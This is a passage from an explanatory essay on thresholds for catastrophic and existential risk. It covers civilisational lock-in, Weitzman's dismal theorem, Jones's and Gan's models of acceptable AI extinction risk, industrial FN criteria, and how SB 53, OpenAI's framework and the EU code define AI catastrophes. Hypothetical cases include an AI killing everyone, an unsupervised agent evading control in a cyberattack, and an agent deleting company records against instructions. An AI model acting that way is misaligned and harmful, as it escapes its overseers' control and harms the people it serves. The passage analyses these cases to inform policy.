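| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

The delay itself would matter much less. If humanity would otherwise last for a million years, a 1,000-year delay would take up only 0.1% of that time. With Greaves's fraction at 50%, the collapse would become an existential catastrophe if rebuilding took more than about 7,000 years, because the survivors would then be more likely to die out than to recover. At 90%, rebuilding would have to take more than about 23,000 years.

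An annual risk ten times as high would cut both figures to a tenth. Two researchers can therefore agree about the death toll and how long rebuilding would take, but disagree about whether a collapse is existential because they expect the survivors to face different dangers. The calculation also assumes that the new civilisation would be as good as the old one. If it were more likely to be a tyranny, a quick recovery could still involve a permanent loss.

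### Can anything short of extinction last?

Most dictatorships and changes in moral values have eventually passed, though they may seem permanent to the people who live through them. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term "persistence scepticism" for the view that the effects of every event except the extinction of human-originating civilisation will eventually fade. If that is right, people can improve the distant future only by helping civilisation survive.

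MacAskill and Assadi argue that persistence scepticism wouldn't even justify Bostrom's maxipok rule, since following that rule also means trying to prevent permanent dictatorships. It would justify only maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives. If an AI killed everyone and built its own civilisation, that narrower aim would still be met, because humans would have created the AI.

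One argument against persistence scepticism is that lock-in may soon become possible. Lock-in here means a state that is effectively permanent, whereas the IPCC's definition requires only that past developments determine or constrain a system's future. A city built around motorways is locked in under the IPCC's definition, even if it could replace the motorways within 50 years.

Artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can do, is one of the two mechanisms they consider most plausible. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. A digital agent could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with an original version to check that its goals had not changed. Someone who controlled the whole world could give such agents a constitution to enforce indefinitely.

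The other mechanism is space settlement. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are far apart and defenders could create protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first groups to claim them could keep them, along with their own values and forms of government.

Lock-in might also happen in stages. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who seizes power for ten years and uses the time to secure another twenty. If someone develops artificial general intelligence within those twenty years, the dictator can use it to make the regime permanent.

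#### Doubts about permanence

Even if an agent's constitution is copied perfectly, the agent may come to apply it differently, because it would have to keep learning to govern a changing world. A rule that protects "persons", for example, might come to cover digital minds that its drafters never considered. Any agent that sometimes acts at random would also have some chance of loosening its own control. Even if a regime had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year, it would have a 63% chance of ending within 10,000 years. MacAskill and Assadi make a good case that lock-in could outlast any past empire, but it is much harder to show that it would last for millions of years.

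Their own example of a strong world government shows how much depends on duration. The government removed a 1% risk of extinction but made civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times, so it did more harm than good. Suppose it instead lasts for only a fraction s of humanity's future, after which civilisation regains its full value. The loss is then 5% × s, so creating the government becomes the better choice when s is below 20%, because the loss is then less than 1%.

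Suppose humanity's future is a million years long and the government has the same chance of falling each year. The switching point is then an annual chance of falling of about 1 in 200,000. If the chance were 1%, the government would last a century on average, and the expected loss would be tiny compared with that from extinction. If it were one in a million, the government would last for about 63% of the future on average, and the expected loss would be about 3%. History can help distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% one, but nobody has observed a government for long enough to distinguish 1 in 200,000 from one in a million.

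A regime's effects may outlast it, however. A world government that suppressed every culture but one for 10,000 years would leave its successors with fewer traditions to revive. It could then still affect the course of history even if none of its institutions survived, and the 5% loss might shrink without disappearing.

MacAskill and Assadi recommend delaying some decisions that could lock in the future, or making them easier to revisit. International treaties on digital rights or space resources could lapse unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming territory in space. These measures have quasi-option value if people would use the extra time to learn which institutions work well. Like waiting to build on the site, they also have drawbacks. If a strong world government were the only protection against a biological weapon that could kill everyone,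 a treaty that let it lapse after 20 years would bring back the risk.

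## Does the economic case for drastic action depend on how the worst outcomes are bounded?

Taleb and colleagues assumed that ruin is an infinite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change without that assumption. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the "dismal theorem", which implies that under certain conditions the expected value of protecting future consumption has no upper limit. Economists can get a finite answer by assuming a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends on the limit they choose.

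### Rising marginal utility

Marginal utility is the value of a little extra consumption of goods and services. It rises as people grow poorer, since $100 matters more to someone who can't afford food than to a millionaire. Economists often assume it equals c<sup>−η</sup>, where c is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 3, halving everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable.

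Weitzman asked how much consumption people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries. Apart from a discount for the delay, the answer is the expected marginal utility across all possible futures. The following invented example sets η to 3.

| Future consumption, as a share of today's | Probability | Marginal utility | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.9% | 1 | 1 |
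| 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The total is about 1,011, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely outcome. An analyst who ignored outcomes with probabilities below 0.5% would get about 11. Putting a cut-off between the two bad outcomes therefore reduces the total by a factor of about 90.

A further 0.01% chance that consumption falls to 0.1% of today's would add 100,000 times today's marginal utility to the average. Each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies marginal utility by 1,000, so the average stays finite only if the probability falls by more than a factor of 1,000 each time. As with tail exponents, the result depends on how quickly worse outcomes become less likely.

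### Why the probability may fall too slowly

In Weitzman's application, extreme warming causes the fall in consumption. He combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity from the IPCC's 2007 report and got a 5% chance of a value above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself might release, such as from thawing permafrost. Climate sensitivity is roughly 1.2°C divided by (1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming, so a sensitivity of 10°C implies a g of 0.88. By one estimate, the extra gases would add 0.067 to g, which raises the sensitivity from 10°C to 22.6°C. After rounding, he assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

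He called these figures "wildly uncertain", and they predate the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity. But the theorem relies on the difficulty of learning about extremes from limited data, not on these figures.

Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If scientists know how spread out the curve is, the probability of a fall in consumption shrinks so quickly as the fall gets larger that expected marginal utility is finite. In practice they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread might be larger than their estimate. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails. More data make the tails thinner, but expected marginal utility remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

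For example, suppose the chance of k successive tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/k<sup>20</sup>. Going from one fall to two divides the probability by about a million, which outweighs the thousandfold rise in marginal utility. Going from ten to eleven divides it by only 6.7, while marginal utility still rises a thousandfold. The contributions to average marginal utility shrink over the first three falls and then grow forever, so an economist who checked only those three would wrongly conclude that the rest could be ignored.

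### The value of civilisation as a bound

Consumption can't keep falling tenfold, because at some point everyone starves. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, D, and treats marginal utility as constant below it. He bases the floor on λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of death. For one person, λ is around 100, so someone would give up about 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. For civilisation, or life on Earth, he thinks λ should be much larger, but nobody knows how large. When η is above 1, the floor is

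D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]<sup>−1/(η−1)</sup>

The next table applies this floor to the invented example.

| λ | Floor on consumption | Contribution of the 0.1% chance | Expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% of today's | 2.8 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 90 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 1,011 |

All three rows use the same probabilities. The dismal theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does, regardless of how many observations scientists have collected.

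### Objections to the theorem

William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. If the probability of extreme losses falls fast enough as the losses get larger, or if marginal utility stops rising, the average is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

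Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the tails are probably fat but objected to the utility function, arguing that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. With a limit, expected marginal utility is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. For example, a thinner-tailed version of the original example might have a 2% chance of consumption falling to 10% of today's and no chance of anything worse. With no limit on marginal utility, the bad outcomes add 1,010 to expected marginal utility in the fat-tailed case and 20 in the thin-tailed one. If marginal utility can't exceed 1,000, they add 11 and 20, so the thin-tailed case is more worrying. The order switches when the limit is about 10,000.

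Antony Millner reviewed the debate in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013). He thought that Weitzman could meet most of the criticisms by extending the model, but that the doubts about the utility function were sound. He added that the usual welfare functions are badly suited to catastrophes that change how many people are alive. This is a serious problem for a model that measures disaster by consumption per person, which might rise if a plague killed half of humanity and left the farms and factories intact.

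The timing of the harm also matters. Gerard Roe and the economist known as the Stand-Up Economist emphasise in a paper that the ocean warms slowly and that very high climate sensitivity takes a long time to have its full effect. At a discount rate of 1% a year, harm in 200 years counts for about 13% as much as harm today, and harm in 1,000 years for about 0.004%. If the fall to 10% of today's consumption came after 200 years and the fall to 1% after 1,000, the milder disaster would dominate, with a contribution of 1.3 compared with 0.04.

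Weitzman had anticipated much of this. He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the distribution, and had done so himself with λ. But he argued that the result could still be very large and would depend on a limit nobody knows how to set. He gave the same answer about timing, since a large enough λ outweighs any given delay. He regarded this sensitivity as the finding itself. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular form.

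Weitzman's reply is convincing when reasonable limits on the worst outcomes lead to different policies, as they do in the invented example, but it doesn't show that they always do. Someone has to vary the limit and see whether the recommendation changes, and Weitzman wanted the theorem's relevance judged case by case.

### Which climate conclusions survive a finite bound?

High expected marginal utility doesn't justify sacrificing almost everything, and Weitzman didn't claim that it does. It is the value of the *first* guaranteed unit of future consumption. That unit would be worth an enormous sacrifice, but the value of additional units falls quickly. If people could set aside stores that guaranteed an extra 5% of today's consumption in every future, the worst outcome in the example would be 6% of today's consumption instead of 1%, and expected marginal utility would fall from 1,011 to about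 8.

The case for paying something still holds. If η is 2, Weitzman's assumptions imply that people should give up a share qλ/(1 + qλ) of their consumption to remove a probability q of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. In his own example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83%.

| λ | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% chance | Worth paying to remove a 0.05% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% of consumption | 5% |
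| 1,000 | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% |

A climate policy that cost 2% of consumption and removed the whole risk would be worthwhile in every cell. But real policies remove only part of a risk. If this one removed a tenth of the 0.05% chance, it would be worthwhile only if λ were above about 400. The case for some insurance is therefore robust, but the right amount depends on λ. For comparison, Weitzman noted that the United States was spending about 3% of its national income on a clean environment.

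Weitzman's advice about research also still holds. Most economic models of climate change estimated the damage from 2°C or 3°C of warming and extended a convenient curve to higher temperatures. Weitzman compared the usual formula, which multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + aT<sup>2</sup>), with an alternative, e<sup>−aT²</sup>. Both curves in the following table give a 2.5% loss at 2.5°C.

| Warming | Consumption left, usual formula | Consumption left, alternative |
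|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 5°C | 91% | 90% |
| 10°C | 71% | 67% |
| 20°C | 38% | 20% |

The curves are almost identical at temperatures that economists could check against experience, but at 20°C marginal utility is about seven times as high on the second if η is 3. It is also hard to believe that warming of 10°C, which Weitzman expected to cause mass extinctions, would reduce consumption by only a third. He recommended less work on central estimates and more on extreme damage and emergency options such as solar geoengineering.

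Computer simulations can miss the extremes too. In 1,000 random draws from the invented example, the worst outcome has a 37% chance of never appearing, although it accounts for 99% of the average. Weitzman therefore wanted modellers to sample extreme outcomes more often than chance would, and to include losses of 99% of consumption or more.

The theorem can't be used to rank one catastrophe against another, because several might have fat tails. Weitzman worried less about asteroids and genetically modified crops because scientists have more evidence that those dangers are limited. That seems reasonable, but it requires roughly comparing probabilities, which would be pointless if the loss were infinite. He acknowledged that his emergency options might also have fat tails.

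### Deriving an acceptable risk of extinction

Putting a finite value on the worst outcome can also produce a probability threshold. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) gives death a utility of zero, so extinction is a very large but finite loss. He then calculates what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's benefits.

He values a year of life at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times average annual consumption. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so continuing is worthwhile. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when that value reaches ten times their annual consumption.

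How soon that happens depends on γ, which plays the same role as Weitzman's η. When γ is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of utility. People should then use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and they should stop after 4.5 years, by which point the total risk is 4%. If the annual chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start with either value of γ.

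Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. If AI is safe, it either raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
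|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds so little when γ is 2 because utility then has an upper limit. Jones (2025) gives an everyday example in a presentation: "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV". On Jones's scale, people today already have 6 of a possible 7 units of utility, so infinite consumption would add only one, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway.

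When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing. It is the dismal theorem in reverse, because an unlimited gain dominates the average instead of an unlimited loss.

People may also disagree because their circumstances differ. If γ is 2 and AI raises consumption by 10% a year, someone with average consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7%. Someone with half the average should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only 0.8%. Any single threshold for humanity will suit some of these people better than others.

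#### Longer lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction because a lower chance of dying from other causes offsets the added chance of dying in an extinction. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future a third more valuable even if consumption stays the same, which is enough on its own to justify a 25% risk of extinction.

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if lifespans stay the same but raises it if they get longer. If γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case, because people have a larger future to lose, and raises it from 30% to 91% in the second. Part of the reason for the increase is that Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, he fixes the number of births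 and doubles life expectancy, and the acceptable risk is 50%. Both results depend on counting a larger population as a benefit. Anyone who doesn't count it as one, or who thinks that killing everyone is more than ten times as bad as killing a tenth of humanity, should set a lower limit.

The right policy can depend on whether AI is assumed to lengthen lives. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If γ is 2, either figure exceeds the acceptable level of risk when AI brings only faster growth, but is well below it when AI also doubles lifespans.

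#### Waiting and spending

The derived limits come from comparing using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. With his parameters, if γ is 2, growth is 10% and lives become longer, the highest acceptable risk is 29%. If the risk is 10% now, using AI is therefore far better than never using it, but waiting ten years is better still if the delay would reduce the risk to below about 5%. After its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, an online extension of the model, also called *The AI Dilemma*, similarly found that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

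Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. In his main scenario, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output a year, even if future generations count for nothing.

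Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main scenario, even the first dollar isn't worth spending if the risk is below roughly 0.3%. The exact percentages are unreliable because nobody has measured how much each dollar reduces the risk. The conclusion that spending should increase is more secure, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

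*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the unknown productivity of safety research as the central problem. Gan limits the monthly risk of catastrophe to a chosen level, close to 1%, and requires that no stage of AI development arrive more than 12 months late. In his scenario, the most advanced model would carry 57 times the permitted risk without new safety research, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. At his estimate of its productivity, this would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as he estimates, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

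One policy that can keep them leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a forecasting group's judgement, not from data. Gan doesn't convert lives and services into a common unit, so he can't say whether 8% is acceptable. Under Jones's limits for 10% growth, 8% would be too high if γ is 2 and lifespans stay the same, but acceptable if lifespans double.

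## What thresholds do safety regulators, AI laws and AI developers use?

Jones and Gan had to choose their own limits on the risk from AI. Regulators of older industries have published risk limits for decades, usually as an annual probability of death. AI laws and company policies mostly set a harm threshold or a capability threshold instead, without specifying an acceptable probability.

### Limits on individual risk

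Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives the following boundaries for one person's annual risk of death.

| Annual risk of death | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | unacceptable | reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional cases |
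| Between that limit and 1 in a million | tolerable | reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | broadly acceptable | usually nothing more |

In the middle region, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a factory exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 annual risk of death, and a new valve would halve that risk. The valve would prevent an average of 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth about £5,000 at HSE's 2001 value of about £1 million per death prevented. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the valve if it cost £8,000 a year, but HSE would probably require it. The factory could refuse if the valve cost £500,000 a year. The threshold for "grossly disproportionate" therefore lies somewhere between those two costs.

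The framework's upper limit gives everyone a right to some protection, however much the activity benefits others. Below that limit, costs and benefits matter more. HSE argues that using only a limit can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, and that using only cost-benefit analysis would allow any risk if the benefits were large enough.

In practice, risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks", and it also acts on some risks in the lowest region. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year in the late 1990s, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants bore the danger. After four young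 people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities, even though few people had died in them.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), many regulators have adopted the same figure for individual risk, 1 in a million a year. They agree partly because some copied others. But regulators can have good reasons to differ. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, explains in its guidance that other industries need not have exactly the same limits as nuclear power, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

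### The benzene decision

In the United States, a court made a threshold part of the law without giving it a number. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on benzene, an industrial solvent. The rule cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011). Studies had shown that benzene causes cancer at high exposures. In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Justice Stevens saw the main question as whether this evidence was enough to justify the new standard.

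An appeal court had already rejected OSHA's rule because, in its view, Congress had not given the agency "unbridled discretion" to make workplaces absolutely free of risk regardless of cost, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion. The Supreme Court also set the rule aside in 1980. A plurality of four of the nine justices held that OSHA must first find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a group that campaigns for free enterprise.

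Deciding whether a risk is "significant" requires a probability threshold, and the justices disagreed about who should choose it and whether costs should also matter. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Chief Justice Burger thought the Secretary of Labor had wide discretion to decide which risks were significant. Justice Powell thought OSHA had failed to show a significant risk at 10 parts per million. Even if it had shown one, he would have required the costs to bear a reasonable relation to the benefits.

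The test also involves a confidence threshold, as a later decision on cottonseed oil mills shows. Medical experts agreed that dust in these mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills, and they recommended monitoring the workers' health. But according to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, the Secretary found in 1985 that there was insufficient evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. The Secretary did not have to show that the dust was safe. HSE, by contrast, leans towards stricter measures when risks are uncertain and does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, whereas under the benzene decision uncertainty can prevent the regulator from acting.

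### Limits on large accidents

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish between scattered deaths and a disaster. If 50 people each face a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, the average is one death every 200 years, whether they die separately or all together once in 10,000 years.

To distinguish these cases, regulators plot an FN curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. An FN criterion is a line that the curve must not cross.

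HSE's own criterion sets one limit, for accidents that kill 50 or more people. HSE considers a major industrial site intolerable if such accidents would happen there more often than once in 5,000 years. The limit comes from installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

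#### How the slope changes a verdict

To judge accidents that kill 10 or 500 people, a regulator has to extend that point into a line. A straight line on a logarithmic graph has the formula

C(N) = L/N<sup>α</sup>

Here C(N) is the highest permitted frequency, L is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person, and the slope is −α. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if α is 1, and a hundred times as rare if α is 2. For a line through HSE's point, L is 0.01 if α is 1 and 0.5 if α is 2.

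Now consider an invented refinery and gas terminal, each of which can have only one kind of accident.

| | Refinery | Gas terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an accident | 10 | 500 |
| Expected frequency | once in 400 years | once in 100,000 years |
| Limit with a slope of −1 | once in 1,000 years: fails | once in 50,000 years: passes |
| Limit with a slope of −2 | once in 200 years: passes | once in 500,000 years: fails |
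| Expected deaths per year | 0.025 | 0.005 |

Changing the slope reverses both results. The terminal fails under the steeper line, even though it would cause a fifth as many deaths on average. *Societal risk criteria*, by the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, describes this as deliberate, because a steep slope reflects an aversion to accidents with many deaths and favours designs that cannot cause them.

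The slope matters even more for global catastrophes. For events that kill 10 million people, the first line permits one in a billion years and the second permits one in 200 trillion years, a 200,000-fold difference. HSE never intended its criterion for such events, and the size of the difference shows that a limit for factories gives little guidance about them.

Published limits vary widely even for ordinary industrial accidents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite a survey in which the acceptable annual frequency of accidents killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss regulator considers anything above 1 in a billion unacceptable, so an annual risk of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the British limit but forbidden under the Swiss rules.

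#### Evans and Verlander's criticism

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that FN criteria can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Whether a risk meets the criterion depends only on the point where its FN curve is highest relative to the criterion line.

Suppose the limit is 1/N a year. One railway's curve follows the line exactly up to 100 deaths, so it just passes. Its expected deaths per year are the sum of F for every N, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. A second railway has only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens once in 90 years on average. It causes about 1.1 deaths a year but fails, because the limit for 100 deaths is once in 100 years.

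The verdict can also depend on how a regulator groups the hazards. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example of two systems with the same limit of 1/N, meaning that accidents killing at least N people may happen at most 1/N times a year. System 1 kills 10 people once in 10 years and system 2 kills 100 people once in 100 years, so both are just tolerable. If the regulator judges them as one system, the combined limit should be 2/N. Accidents killing at least 10 people then happen 0.11 times a year, compared with a limit of 0.2, and accidents killing at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year, compared with a limit of 0.02. The combined system uses at most 55% of its allowance, so if the owners merged, they could have accidents about 80% more often and still pass. If the regulator kept the limit at 1/N, the merged company would fail by 10%, even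 though neither system had changed.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. These averages can be added, so two systems that each meet their own limit together meet the combined limit. A regulator who considered large accidents especially bad could give deaths in them more weight.

HSE accepts that FN curves have drawbacks but has found them helpful "in the absence of much else". The curves let a regulator compare an industrial site with natural disasters, and they show the risk of large accidents, which an average hides. An average of 0.005 deaths a year, for example, would not show that the gas terminal could kill 500 people in a single accident. This is a good reason to draw the curve and to investigate a site that comes close to the line. But the criticism rules out using the line alone to approve or reject a site.

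### What counts as a catastrophe in AI law and company policy?

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both use numerical harm thresholds for AI. The framework is the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and its figures below are from the April 2025 version. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control, one of the systemic risks it covers, without a minimum death toll.

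| | SB 53 | OpenAI, 2025 | EU code, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | thousands killed or gravely injured | no minimum |
| Financial damage | more than $1 billion in property | hundreds of billions of dollars | no minimum |
| How AI must be involved | one incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or a cyberattack without human oversight, or evades control | a capability in a category the company tracks | people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
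| Main response | publish and follow a safety framework | add safeguards before release, or during development at the highest level | assess and mitigate the risk |

The thresholds also differ in how much financial damage they treat as equivalent to harm to one person. SB 53 equates a death or serious injury with $20 million of damage, OpenAI's figures imply roughly $100 million, and Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition of a global catastrophe implied $1 million.

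The next table applies the definitions to invented incidents. An incident with a "no" in the last column may still fall under another systemic risk in the EU code.

| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's level of harm | EU code, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives terrorists expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | yes | no | no |
| An unsupervised AI agent carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | yes | no | yes, if nobody could reliably stop it |
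| An agent deletes a company's records against instructions, costing $5 million | no | no | arguably |
| Doctors across a country follow a model's bad advice for a year, and 3,000 patients die | no | yes | no |
| A model gives expert help in creating a virus that kills 1 million people | yes | yes | no |

The doctors' case doesn't meet SB 53's definition because it isn't a single incident and doesn't involve any of the kinds of conduct the law lists. It reaches OpenAI's threshold for harm but falls outside the categories that the 2025 framework tracked, which were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Conditions on how a harm is caused can therefore exclude a case with sixty times the required number of deaths.

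New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives automated crime and AI-assisted development of biological weapons as examples of the severe harms the act addresses.

SB 53 and HSE's accident criterion both use a threshold of 50 people, but only HSE adds a frequency, which is once in 5,000 years. A developer therefore knows how large a disaster its framework must cover, but decides for itself how unlikely that disaster must be to be acceptable. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a vague promise may be safer for the company than a precise one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say it remains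 unclear what would count as a violation.

### Capabilities as proxies for risk

Most AI developers decide when to add safeguards by testing what a model can do. A capability threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this from two other kinds of threshold:

- **Compute thresholds** use the amount of computation that went into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
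- **Risk thresholds** state how likely a given harm may be, as HSE's limits do.

Computation is easier to measure than risk or capabilities, but it is the least informative about danger. Risk matters most, but nobody can estimate it reliably for advanced AI. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and the necessary knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. Capabilities are a compromise, because a company can test them before release and many dangers depend on them.

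Capability thresholds leave out the likelihood of harm. A model that could help build a weapon is more dangerous if a thousand people want one than if ten do, and less dangerous if good defences exist. Capability thresholds can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and those for cyberattacks and biological weapons may permit very different levels of risk without anyone intending it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first choose a risk threshold, then use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. For example, suppose a company decides that its model must not raise the annual chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points. It estimates that 100 groups a year try to make a suitable pathogen, and that one success in ten would lead to such an attack.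 If the model raises each group's chance of success by s, the annual risk rises by about 100 × s × 0.1, or 10s, so s can be at most 0.01 percentage points. The company would set its capability threshold at the test result that experts associate with an increase of that size.

If only 10 groups were trying, the model could give each of them ten times as much help. Safeguards that stopped 90% of the groups from using the model would allow the same increase. But if the estimate of 100 groups is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the capability threshold, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set these thresholds, since the public bears most of the risk.

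#### What a limit covers

A risk threshold also has to specify which harms count together. The US aerospace industry used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. It replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but a launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and no other danger, which would have failed under the old limits, would pass under the new one.

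The period a threshold covers also matters. A threshold that counts only harm within 12 months would fit easily into a company's planning, but would exclude an attack that took terrorists three years to prepare.

Limiting the increase in risk that AI causes makes sense for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but it is hard to choose what to compare a new model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use several baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose each company allows its new model to be at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After ten such releases, the risk could be 2.6 times as high, even though every company had kept to its limit. Measuring every increase against the risk in one fixed year would prevent this.

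### What the reviews found missing

Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably without waiting for new research.

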